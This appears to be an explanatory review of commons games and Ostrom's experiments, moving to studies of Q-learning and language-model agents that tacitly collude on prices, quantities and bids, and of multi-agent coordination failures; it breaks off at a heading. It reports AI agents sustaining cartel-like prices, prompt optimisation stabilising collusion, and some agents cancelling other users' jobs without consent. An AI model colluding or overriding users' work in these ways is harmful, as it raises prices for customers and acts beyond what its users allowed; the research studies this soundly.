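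A side payment of between 4 and 9 from the higher-value user to the other solves this, and patient users can sustain it without a contract. Suppose the higher-value user pays about 5.5 each round while the other stays off the lake, and any breach returns both to the equilibrium without payments. The payer could withhold the payment for one round, or the other could accept it and still take 1.5 units, earning an extra 2.25. Neither breach is profitable if δ is at least 0.61, compared with 0.53 for two identical users.

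If the users cannot pay each other, they can take turns. If the higher-value user has the lake to itself in seven rounds out of ten and the other has it in the remaining three, their average payoffs per round are 17.5 and 4.8. Both do better than at the equilibrium, and their total of 22.3 is about halfway between the equilibrium's 20 and the optimum's 25.

### Which agreements would no group walk away from?

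With more than two users, some of them might do better by leaving an agreement together. The core is the set of agreements under which no group could do better for its members on its own. What a group could get on its own depends on how the others would react to its departure, so whether the core contains any agreements can depend on what is assumed about that reaction.

Three identical users with b = 15 earn 18.75 each if they share the optimum equally. If one leaves and the other two keep acting as a single player, the one who left earns 25. Each user would then demand at least 25 to stay. These demands add up to 75, more than the 56.25 available, so the core is empty. If the other two instead act separately, a user who leaves earns only 14.06, and a pair who leave earn 25 between them instead of 37.5, so the equal split is in the core. If those who leave expect the rest to overuse the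 lake so heavily that leaving earns them nothing, every division of the optimum is in the core.

In *Coalitions in Routing Games*, Blocq and Orda (2013) studied users who each control a noticeable amount of traffic and can split it over several paths between the same two points. They pessimistically valued each coalition at the lowest cost it can guarantee itself whatever the others do, since some users of a real network may be malicious or bad at choosing routes. They also ruled out side payments, because users cannot transfer delay to one another.

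Blocq and Orda's answer depends on how users measure cost. If a user cares only about the worst link it uses, every optimal routing is in the core. A coalition with more traffic can guarantee itself a lower cost, so no group can guarantee itself a lower cost than all the users can achieve together. They also examined a version of the nucleolus, a rule that selects one especially fair outcome in the core. Under this rule, either the routing is optimal or only the smallest user fares worse than at the optimum. If the two smallest users have equal traffic, the routing is optimal.

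If a user instead adds up the delays of all its traffic, some optimal routings fall outside the core, even on parallel links. Suppose two companies each have half of the traffic in Pigou's network, which has a slow one-hour road and a congestible road. One optimal routing puts all of one company's cars on the slow road, for an hour each, and all of the other's on the congestible road, for half an hour each. The company on the slow road would refuse this routing, because it can send half of its cars to the congestible road and average 7/8 of an hour, even if the other company does the most harm it can by keeping all its cars there. Blocq and Orda proved that outsiders who want to do as much harm as possible always behave this way, like individual drivers who each take the fastest route.

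They also proved that, on parallel links, the core always contains the optimal routing in which each user splits its traffic across the links in the same proportions as the overall optimum. Under this routing, each company in Pigou's network averages 45 minutes.

An agreement in the core does not prevent cheating, because the core assumes that agreements are binding. If one company keeps to the proportional routing, the other can cut its average trip from 45 minutes to 43 by sending more cars down the congestible road. The time saved in this network follows the same formula as the payoffs on the lake, so grim trigger also deters cheating here if δ is at least 0.53.

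### Experiments with people

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, put groups of people in this position in the laboratory. They compared talk alone, penalties alone, and a single discussion followed by the chance to penalise. Ostrom (2005) describes the design. In each round, eight people each received 10 or 25 tokens and divided them between a market that paid 5 cents per token and a common resource. When the group put X tokens into the resource, it produced 23X − 0.25X² cents, which the participants shared in proportion to their tokens. After subtracting the 5 cents that each token could have earned elsewhere, a participant who put in x_i tokens gained

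0.25 × x_i(72 − X) cents.

In the shared-resource game with b = 72 and eight users, each user puts in 8 tokens at the equilibrium, for a total of 64, while the optimal total is 36. The equilibrium yields 39.5 percent of the greatest possible gain.

Each experiment ran for 20 to 30 rounds, and participants knew that it would last no more than two hours. Given this limit, the standard theory predicts 8 tokens each in every round. It also predicts that talking will change nothing, since nobody enforces promises, and that nobody will pay to penalise others. The table gives the average gains that Ostrom reports, as shares of the greatest possible gain.

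| Condition | Tokens each | Gain | Gain after the cost of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 10 | 37% | |
| No communication | 25 | −3% | |
| Discussion before every round | 10 | close to 100% | |
| Discussion before every round | 25 | 62% | |
| Penalties, no discussion | 25 | 39% | no improvement |
| One discussion, then penalties | 25 | 85% | 69% |
| Group chose its own penalties | 25 | 93% | 90% |
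| Group declined to adopt penalties | 25 | 56% | |

Without communication, groups whose members each had 10 tokens came close on average to the equilibrium of 8 tokens per person, but individuals rarely put in exactly 8. Many raised their use when the last round had paid more than 5 cents a token and cut it when it had paid less, so total use kept rising and falling. Groups whose members each had 25 tokens would have earned slightly more by leaving the resource alone.

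In the discussion treatment, participants agreed on a plan before each round, then made their decisions in private. Afterwards they learned the total but not who had put in what. With 10 tokens each, they broke their agreements in 19 of 368 decisions (5 percent). When the total was too high, they scolded the unknown culprit, who usually went back to the agreed amount. With 25 tokens, the defection rate was 13 percent. Ostrom attributes this to a greater temptation, but a cheat with more tokens can also do more damage. If the others keep to the optimum, a participant who puts in all 10 tokens cuts the others' gains by 15 percent. A participant with 25 tokens who plays a best response puts in about 20 and cuts them by 44 percent.

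Participants also paid 5 to 20 cents to fine one another 10 to 80 cents. Most fines went to people who had overused the resource, though a few looked like revenge on people suspected of imposing earlier fines. Without discussion, the fees and fines cost as much as the extra cooperation brought in.

The groups that chose their own penalties did best, with a defection rate of 4 percent, compared with 42 percent in the groups that declined. But only six groups had the choice, four of which adopted penalties, and all the participants had played before. The groups most willing to cooperate may also have been most willing to adopt penalties, so the penalties may explain only part of the difference.

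Ostrom (1998) notes in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* that participants were quick to scold and even overused fines, but none played grim trigger, the permanent punishment that the theory of repeated games uses to explain cooperation. Fishers and farmers who manage shared resources for long periods tend to start with mild sanctions and increase them for repeat offenders. This makes sense if some apparent cheating is a mistake or bad luck.

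Later experiments, several of which Ostrom describes, confirmed that people overuse the resource when they cannot talk and do much better when they can. Rocco and Warglien replicated both results in 1995, but computer messages helped less than talking face to face. Cardenas ran the game with more than two hundred Colombian villagers who depended on local forests, asking them how many months a year they would spend gathering wood. They reached 58 percent of the optimal return without communication and 76 percent with it. In Casari and Plott's experiment, Caltech students reached 28 percent without communication, which is worse than the equilibrium.

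Unequal endowments did not prevent agreement. Hackett, Schlager and Walker gave half of each group 24 tokens and the other half 8, so participants had to settle who would cut back and by how much. After face-to-face discussion, total use was close to the optimum.

Outsiders did more damage. Schmitt, Swope and Walker let only six of the eight participants talk. When the other two could put in as much as they liked, the gain after discussion was just 6 percent, and the talkers broke half of their agreements. When the other two had to put in between 4 and 12 tokens, the gain was 80 percent. The talkers could see only the total, so whenever it was too high they could blame the outsiders, and some of them used this to hide their own cheating. Users in Green and Porter's model also cannot tell cheating from other causes of a bad result, but they respond with a punishment that everyone expects,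 whereas the agreements in this experiment broke down.

The evidence for penalties is more mixed. Casari and Plott tested a rule from villages in the Italian Alps, where a person who reported a violation received a share of the fine. In their strong version, which moves the equilibrium close to the optimum, groups reached 94 percent of the optimum, or 77 percent after the cost of inspections. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* repeated a 2006 experiment in seven laboratories and met all its criteria for a successful replication in five. There, most participants joined groups that allowed penalties and rewards, and they earned more than participants in other groups. They were contributing to a shared project, not using a resource, but *Peer punishment across payoff equivalent public good and common pool resource experiments* (Kingsley 2015) found that penalties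 increase cooperation about equally in both kinds of game.

Imposed rules can work less well than communication. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis told some of the Colombian groups that a new regulation limited each villager to the optimal one month in the forest, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding the limit. These villagers spent more time in the forest and earned less than villagers who had no regulation but could talk to one another.

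## Do learning agents end up at the equilibrium or at the joint optimum?

In the laboratory, people who shared a resource without talking earned about the equilibrium payoff or less. Software agents that set prices, quantities or bids usually cannot talk either, yet many earn more than the equilibrium payoff. Agents that learn by trial and error tend to exceed it when they set prices and can remember past rounds. Language models often exceed it within a few dozen rounds, but the outcome depends heavily on the model and its instructions, and some models charge more than a cartel would.

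### The collusion index

Researchers often place these outcomes on a scale used by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, the starting point for most of this research:

collusion index = (average profit − Nash profit) / (joint-maximum profit − Nash profit).

The index is 0 if the agents earn what they would at the one-shot Nash equilibrium and 1 if they earn as much as a cartel. With b = 15, two users of the lake earn 25 each at the equilibrium and 28.125 each as a cartel, so if they earn 27.5 each, the index is 0.8.

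The index measures the share of the possible gain that the agents capture, not the size of the gain. An index of 0.8 means that each user earns 10 percent more than at the equilibrium if there are two users, and 2.6 times as much as at the equilibrium if there are ten. The index is negative if profits are below the equilibrium level, which can happen when prices are too low or so high that most customers leave.

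The index also leaves out everyone except the agents. On the radio band with a bandwidth of 1, an index of 1 means that social welfare is a quarter higher than at the equilibrium. If the same firms' customers did not slow one another down, it would mean welfare was a quarter lower.

### Agents that learn from their own profits

Calvano and colleagues studied two firms that sell similar products, each of which costs 1 to make. A firm that charges p_i sells

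e^((2 − p_i)/0.25) / (1 + the sum of e^((2 − p_j)/0.25) over all firms)

units, where the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. At the equilibrium, both firms charge 1.47 and earn 0.223 per round. A cartel would charge 1.92 and earn 0.338 per firm. Many later studies use the same market.

Each firm set its price with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values. The table has an entry for every combination of a situation (here, the two prices in the last round) and a price the firm could charge next. After each round, the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

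new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how fast new results replace old ones, and δ is the discount factor. The algorithm usually picks the price with the highest value but sometimes tries a random one, which it does less often over time.

The two algorithms learned to charge more than the equilibrium price, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and over several rounds both returned to the high price. This is a milder version of the punishments that sustain collusion in the theory of repeated games. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that later researchers found similar behaviour in firms that choose quantities under random demand and in firms that use more advanced algorithms.

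One objection is that the algorithms learn too slowly to matter. They needed about a million rounds, which would take 114 years in a real market where prices change about once an hour, the comparison that *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) makes. But the same paper shows that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster in some runs.

Exploration also makes collusion harder to learn. A rival that is trying prices at random cannot punish anyone for undercutting it, so colluding with it cannot be the best response. Agents can therefore learn to collude only once exploration has mostly stopped. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, describes research in which Q-learning firms did not collude at all if they explored enough, and in which collusion learned in training broke down when the firms moved to the market itself. It also notes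 that there is little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices.

High prices can also arise without any threat of punishment. Q-learning updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged, so a firm that explores too little may never discover that undercutting pays. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) finds that this is a greater risk when firms explore little, learn fast and have more to gain from high prices. It also warns that a regulator who looks for punishment, as Calvano and colleagues did, could miss it. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) distinguishes prices above the competitive level from collusion, in which the firms' behaviour jointly sustains those prices. Customers pay the same either way, but the high prices may not last if firms have simply failed to learn, because a new rival could profitably undercut them.

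Evidence from real markets is less direct, because researchers can rarely see which algorithm a seller uses. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. In places with two competing stations, margins rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did.

### Learning agents on a shared radio band

Zai and Berry used deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of values with a neural network. Each wireless company has its own small neural network, which takes as input what all the companies did in the last K rounds and selects one of ten prices or ten quantities. The companies do not know the demand for their service. In the main experiments, one established company with a licensed band competes with two entrants on a shared band.

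When the companies set prices and had no memory (K = 0), they ended up at the lowest price available, which is the competitive outcome. With more memory, they learned higher prices. This makes sense because a company that cannot see what its rivals charged cannot respond to a price cut.

Memory mainly affected the entrants. The established company stayed close to its equilibrium behaviour under both price and quantity competition, and the entrants stayed close to theirs under quantity competition.

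Zai and Berry also tested two companies whose customers do not slow one another down. The table shows averages for the two.

| | Learned | Nash | Cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting prices: price | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Setting prices: sales per company | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Setting prices: revenue per company | 0.065 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Setting quantities: price | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Setting quantities: sales per company | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
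| Setting quantities: revenue per company | 0.106 | 0.111 | 0.125 |

The collusion index is about 0.5 for price-setting and −0.4 for quantity-setting. The quantity-setting companies earned only 5 percent less than at the equilibrium, but the index makes this shortfall look large because even a perfect cartel would earn only 12.5 percent more than at the equilibrium.

Zai and Berry attribute the near-equilibrium quantities to the quantity game being a potential game, in which players who take turns playing their best response always reach an equilibrium. But Q-learning agents do not play best responses, and in other studies, such as Waltman and Kaymak (2008), they learned to produce less than the equilibrium quantity and earned more.

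The price-setting result may also be closer to an equilibrium than it looks. Total sales of 0.84 mean that customers paid about 0.16 on average, so the companies must have sold little when they charged more. If they chose from the same prices as in Zai and Berry's companion paper (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95), both charging 0.15 is an equilibrium of a single round. Each company then sells 0.425 and earns 0.064, while one that cut its price to 0.05 would earn 0.048. The sales and profits at 0.15 nearly match what the agents learned.

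The same pattern appears on the shared band without the established company, where the learned prices gave a cartel price of collusion of 0.886, so welfare was about 13 percent higher than at the competitive outcome. Zai and Berry attribute this to tacit collusion at low prices that eased congestion. But 0.886 is exactly the welfare at a price of 0.05 divided by the welfare at 0.15, and both prices are equilibria with two firms. The agents may therefore have produced this gain by learning the better of two equilibria instead of learning to collude.

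### Language models that set prices

Language models have already learned about markets from text, so they don't need a million rounds of practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw the last 100 rounds of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written for itself. The agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit, but were not told the demand formula or that their rival was also a program.

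The experiment used two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated that the agent should not do anything that undermined profitability. The second said that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more. Both versions led to prices and profits above the equilibrium. Under the first, profits were close to a cartel's, and some prices were higher than a cartel's.

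One possible reason is that agents with the first version of the instructions wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 percent of a cartel's markup over cost. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by almost the same amount.

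The agents also reacted to each other's prices. For each dollar its rival had cut from its price in the previous round, an agent charged about 10 cents less under the first version and about 2 cents less under the second. Fish and colleagues see this as consistent with rewards and punishments.

However, these reactions seem too weak to deter undercutting. The first figure implies that an agent would eventually match only a fifth of a permanent price cut, even after accounting for how the reactions persist. A firm that lowered its price from 1.92 to 1.65 would then earn 0.39 per round instead of 0.34. The estimate comes from ordinary price changes during the runs, so a sudden large cut might provoke a stronger reaction. If not, the high prices persisted because neither agent tried hard enough to undercut the other.

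Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make collusion harder, barely changed the average price (1.685 instead of 1.689). The result also holds for a newer model, GPT-5.2. In February 2026, pairs of GPT-5.2 agents given the first version of the instructions charged 1.79 on average and earned 0.272 each, for an index of 0.43.

These instructions were written by hand, but companies can also use a language model to improve them. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, GPT-5.2 agents sold competing products in four simulated markets. Another language model studied the records and rewrote the agents' instructions to raise profits. The process was repeated three times. Total profit did not change significantly, but prices became steadier and each seller's profit moved closer to its share of a cartel's profit. The improvement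 carried over to four new markets. The final instructions included keeping a stable discount relative to the competitor and avoiding identical prices.

Both sellers used the same instructions, and the optimiser learned from the records of both, so in effect it advised the whole market. A company that optimised only its own agent might not get the same result.

### Sellers that differ, and more of them

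Real competitors are unlikely to use identical agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when agents differ, using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in the same market. They told some agents to be patient (δ = 0.95) and others to care only about the current round (δ = 0), and they hid the rival's past prices from some agents. They later repeated the main tests with GPT-5-mini. The table gives each average price and the index that would result if both sellers charged it.

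| Sellers | DeepSeek price | Index | GPT-5-mini price | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 0.91 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| One patient, one not | 1.62 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 0.96 |
| Only one sees the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 0.36 | 2.09 | 0.83 |
| Neither patient | 1.47 | 0 | 1.05 | −1.7 |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers weaken collusion in both models, because they lower the price. Judging by profits, this holds for DeepSeek, but the opposite seems true for GPT-5-mini. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged so much more than a cartel would that they lost many customers and earned little more than at the equilibrium. Differences between the sellers brought prices down towards the cartel's level, which helped customers but also raised profits.

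Some differences between paired agents affected the price less than others. Pairing the DeepSeek model with a smaller version of itself left the price almost unchanged, at 1.78. Pairing it with a Q-learning agent kept the price at 1.51 if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 if it was still learning. Neither pairing with a Q-learner settled on a stable price within 1,000 rounds.

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient DeepSeek sellers from two to five. They found that prices with two, three, four and five sellers were 22, 36, 11 and 3 percent above 1.47, the equilibrium price for two sellers. But the equilibrium price falls as sellers are added. In this market, each firm's equilibrium markup over cost is 0.25/(1 − s), where s is the share of customers who buy from it. For a cartel, s is the share who buy from any of the firms, so the cartel price rises with the number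 of products. The table uses the correct benchmark for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Equilibrium price | Cartel price | Price charged | Share of the way to the cartel price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 26% |

Three sellers reached the joint optimum exactly. With five sellers, prices never settled, and the table gives the average of the lowest price in the final round, which is still 15 percent above the equilibrium price. The results support the traditional view that collusion is harder with more firms, but only when there are at least four sellers.

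The choice of model may matter more than the number of sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* put four sellers in the same market, using the cheapest current model from each of four companies, with 20 runs of 200 rounds per combination. When all four sellers used the same model, the average index was as follows.

| Model | Index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 |
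| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 2.62 |

A cartel of four would charge 2.05. The GPT agents have the lowest index and the highest price, because in most runs their prices drifted far above the cartel's, which left both customers and firms worse off than under a cartel. The averages also hide large differences between runs. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the equilibrium price and half well above it. In 4 of the 20 Gemini markets, all four sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there, earning less than half of the equilibrium profit.

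Mixing models did not significantly reduce collusion on average. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had an index of 0.92, higher than either model reached alone, while markets with one seller of each model had an index of 0.02. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest opening price on average, so markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at higher prices. Other sellers benefited more from this than Gemini did. In markets shared with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 and DeepSeek charged 1.79, which gave the DeepSeek sellers an index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini.

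DeepSeek could keep undercutting because Gemini rarely responded. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the round after a rival undercut them only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers 18 percent. Yet if all four sellers charge the cartel price, one that cuts its price to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. As in the GPT-4 experiments, high prices seem to last partly because the agents stop looking for more profitable ones.

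A small pilot in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested whether high prices depend on the particular agents. Two GPT-6-Luna agents set prices for 30 rounds in each of five markets. They settled near the cartel price in three markets and charged more than that in the other two. The pilot then continued each of the three colluding markets for ten rounds under three conditions. Prices stayed in the collusive range in all 30 rounds with the same agents, in 9 when a fresh copy replaced one agent, and in 1 when fresh copies replaced both. The replacements did not restore competition, since the new agents opened near the highest price mentioned in their instructions, well above the cartel price.

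### Language models that choose quantities

Experiments in which agents choose quantities come closest to the shared-resource game. Yao and colleagues had Gemini agents play it. When told to maximise only the current round's payoff, the agents played their best responses and reached the Nash equilibrium. When told to maximise the total over several rounds, they changed their quantities slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. Play was unstable when the researchers did not say how long the game would last.

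With some hints about cooperation, the agents moved to the joint optimum. In a game with b = 15, both agents started at the equilibrium quantity of 5. In round 2, one cut back to 4, which slightly lowered its own payoff. The second agent cut back in response, and by round 5 both were taking 3.75.

The researchers then made one player take 5.625, the most profitable way to cheat. The other agent punished this by raising its quantity to 5. The cheating player cut back to 2.5 in the next round, and after that single round of compensation the agent returned to 3.75.

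Cooperation faded near the end of the ten-round game. One agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9, and in round 10 an agent took 5.25, the best response to 4.5. Fully rational players who knew which round was the last would not have cooperated in any round.

Yao and colleagues describe this behaviour with a formula in which each agent maximises its own payoff, plus θ times the other's payoff, minus a penalty for the difference between their quantities. When θ is 0, the agent is selfish, and when θ is 1, two identical agents reach the joint optimum. The estimated θ rises from 0 to 1 as trust builds and falls again near the end.

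This works better as a description than as an explanation. Each round gives one quantity per agent, which is not enough to determine both θ and the size of the penalty. For example, Yao and colleagues explain an agent's choice of 5 in response to cheating as a sudden dislike of inequality. But 5 is also the equilibrium quantity, so the agent may have gone back to the equilibrium.

Cooperation broke down in two situations. When the two agents' values for the resource differed slightly, they still took similar amounts, but beyond a certain difference they abruptly switched to best responses. The joint optimum would require the lower-value user to take nothing, so it is not surprising that they didn't reach it without side payments. In games with more than two players, agents cooperated if they could see each other's choices but behaved erratically if they saw only the total. An agent can calculate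 its own payoff from the total but can't tell who is holding back. Ostrom's participants also saw only the total and did much better, but they could talk.

Agents can also collude by dividing up markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, two firms run by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o agents could each make two products, and each firm had a lower cost for one of them. Without communicating, each withdrew from the product the other could make more cheaply. This reduces the cost of production but leaves customers with a single seller for each product.

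*Institutional AI* (2026) repeated this experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash to test ways to prevent collusion. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. An instruction not to collude did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Keppo and colleagues found that a similar instruction was extremely effective for GPT-5-mini agents that set prices. With the instruction, two patient agents charged 1.04, almost exactly what the product cost to make. This is below the equilibrium price, so the agents gave up nearly all their profit instead of competing normally. It is unclear whether the two studies' results differ because of the model, the wording or the type of competition.

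### Language models that bid

Yao and colleagues also had two Gemini agents bid under Kelly's rule for a link worth 2 to each of them. At the equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. The researchers told the agents that both would gain by lowering their bids together, and suggested bidding low as a signal, matching low bids and punishing high ones.

In one game, the first agent soon dropped its bid to 0.1 and the second to 0.2. The first agent's share fell to a third, but its payoff still rose to 0.57. It kept bidding 0.1 because it reasoned that the second agent would match that bid after seeing it. Over three sessions of ten rounds, the agents came close to the highest joint payoff. They did not communicate, but their instructions had already given them the plan. The experiment therefore shows that language models can carry out a scheme to lower bids, but it does not show that they would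 come up with one.

Fish and colleagues gave their bidders a weaker hint. Two GPT-4 agents bid against each other repeatedly for an item worth v to each of them, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. At the equilibrium, both bid v and earn nothing. When the instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents often bid well below v and earned 0.115v each on average. When the instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often, they earned 0.006v each. The most they could earn by colluding is v/2 each, so the index is 0.23 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

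Yao and colleagues call low bidding cooperation, while Fish and colleagues call it collusion. Yao and colleagues leave the seller out of their measure of social welfare. In both experiments, lower bids only move money from the seller to the bidders.

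## Why do groups of AI agents sharing a resource fall short of the joint optimum?

Many AI agents share a resource without setting prices, quantities or bids, for example by running jobs on one computing budget, booking slots in one calendar or choosing between two servers. In 2026 experiments, most groups of this kind fell well short of the joint optimum. The agents often passed up moves that would have helped both themselves and the group, so the shared-resource game, in which each agent's best response harms the others, explains at most part of the shortfall.

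### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares two ways of serving several users who need the same resource, using 77 scenarios in four simulated environments. A coordinator is a single agent that receives every user's request, so it acts as a coalition of all the users. In a team, each user has a separate agent, and the agents either can or cannot message one another.

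In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers ask agents to manage their overnight AI jobs. The jobs share a budget of tokens, the units in which providers measure a language model's output, and the budget is too small to finish them all. The score is the total value of the jobs finished by morning, as a share of the highest value possible within the budget.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
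|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Team that can talk | 30% | 12% |
| Silent team | 7% | 2% |

A group sharing a budget can end up with almost nothing. In one scenario, four users have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the shared budget is 100 million. The jobs start automatically and take about 15 hours each. If nobody steps in, they use up the budget in a little over five hours, when each job is about a third done, and unfinished jobs earn nothing.

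Paliskara and colleagues did not calculate equilibria, but their scenario's figures show that doing nothing is not an equilibrium. One user, Nadia, has 40 jobs that each run on one worker process. If her agent gave ten of them four workers each, those ten would finish in under four hours, before the money ran out, so an agent that cared only about its own user would act.

Many agents never acted. As teams that could talk grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. It also seems that no agent took responsibility for ranking the jobs. Adding a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that directs the others, raised the score at every team size. With 4 or 8 users, a lead told to rank jobs strictly by value per token did better than the coordinator. That comparison favours the lead, because the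 researchers had asked the coordinator only to do its best for everyone.

Even the coordinators fell far short of the optimum. The Opus team lost 70 points, and 34 of those disappear when one agent serves everyone. The Sonnet team lost 88, and 20 of those disappear. The rest of the loss doesn't come from dividing the work among agents. Some of it may come from the scoring, because the agents never saw each job's value and had to infer it from what users wrote, such as that a job fed an executive review on Monday or could wait until Friday.

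Some of the loss also comes from agents not interfering with other users' jobs. Any agent could cancel any job. Opus 5 never cancelled or shrank another user's job without consent, while the GPT and Qwen models did so about 4 to 7 times per run. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Users might still prefer agents that leave their work alone.

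### When a lead is not enough

In the second environment, four users each want a code fix merged before a release deadline, and the tests that each fix must pass run on one or two shared machines. In the hardest scenario, the fixes need 130 minutes of testing and only 105 are available, so the best plan drops one fix. Averaged over three scenarios, Opus 5 teams delivered 81 percent of the best possible value, compared with 92 percent for coordinators, and Sonnet 5 teams delivered 78 percent, compared with 93 percent. The coordinators nearly always merged the more valuable of two fixes first, while the teams did so less than half the time.

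Adding a lead with no further guidance lowered the score in the hardest scenario from 65 to 38 percent for Opus and from 55 to 44 percent for Sonnet. Showing all the agents the release manager's order of priority helped. Opus then reached 97 percent without a lead. Sonnet reached only 67 percent, but 95 percent once its agents also learned that the last fix on the list was out. The researchers ran most of these versions only five times per scenario, and they did not give the coordinators the ranking.

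The third environment is a fully booked clinic. When an urgent patient calls, an agent has to move someone's routine appointment and rebook it. In the harder version, the facts arrive in separate calls. For example, a man on a blood thinner asks to postpone a test, and his daughter mentions in her own call that he has started an antibiotic that interferes with the drug. Teams that could talk handled 70 percent of these cases with Opus 5, 45 percent with Sonnet 5 and 57 percent with GPT-5.6-sol. The coordinators handled 85, 60 and 93 percent, respectively.

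In 80 percent of the cases that Opus teams missed, some agent had all the facts by the end of the morning, but the agents mostly booked the patient on a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, to act on facts heard from relatives and to book before ending the call raised success across all the clinic scenarios from 71 to 95 percent for Opus and from 65 to 92 percent for Sonnet. Both models' teams then did better than the coordinators, though the coordinators did not get the instructions. The researchers had also kept only scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could mostly solve, which biased the original comparison towards coordinators.

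In the last environment, a group shares a food order or a booking, and one member has a special request. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams did. Someone nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of the runs that agent checked out before the message reached it. Giving a lead agent control of the checkout did no better than rerunning the failed cases. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of the failed Opus runs, compared with 46 percent for a rerun.

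The agents failed to act, rank, read or follow through, and each failure had a different remedy. These failures don't resemble the overfishing of the lake. But the environments are too complicated to determine the equilibrium exactly, so we can't tell from them how much of the loss is strategic.

### Nine agents and two servers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, used a game small enough to solve. Each agent has one job and, in each round, sends it to server A or server B, or waits. If a server gets more requests than it can handle, a lottery decides which ones succeed. Server A has just recovered from an outage, but the official status report is two rounds old and still lists it as unavailable.

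The main test covers the last round before the deadline. Nine jobs remain, of which A can complete six and B two. Every agent sees a record showing that A has just processed a job. Four of the five models tested (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol) sent all or nearly all of their requests to A. Six jobs finished, and B stood idle.

Suppose instead that seven agents choose A and two choose B. Both servers are then full and eight jobs finish, which is the joint optimum. It is also a Nash equilibrium:

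- An agent at A succeeds with probability 6/7. If it moved to B, it would be one of three agents competing for two places, with a chance of 2/3.
- An agent at B succeeds for certain. If it moved to A, it would be one of eight agents competing for six places, with a chance of 3/4.

Under any other split, at least one agent would gain by moving. So if the agents do not randomise, every equilibrium completes eight jobs, and the price of anarchy is 1.

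When all nine agents choose A, each succeeds with probability 2/3. Any one of them could succeed for certain by moving to B, which would also raise the group's total from six jobs to seven. No agent moved, even though the move would have helped both the agent and the group, unlike in the lake example.

Choosing A can be reasonable for an individual agent. If the other eight each tossed a coin, an agent would succeed 98 percent of the time at A and 44 percent at B. A is the better choice as long as the others pick it less than 81 percent of the time. But the nine agents were copies of one model with identical instructions, so whatever led one to choose A led the others to choose it too.

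Identical agents can do better by randomising. If each chose A with probability 0.81, no agent could gain by changing its own choice, and 7.29 jobs would finish on average. Nine independent agents with a common probability do best at 0.74, which finishes 7.40 jobs on average, and they can reliably finish eight only by dividing roles.

The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, did spread its requests, but it sent 147 of 216 to the smaller server and completed only 4.88 jobs on average.

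Ezaki and colleagues tested whether the agents chose as they did because they did not know how many competitors they had. They told Haiku and Luna that nine jobs remained. Haiku still chose A every time. Luna became more likely to choose A with one layout of the status report and less likely with the other, so its average did not change.

### Different numbers for identical agents

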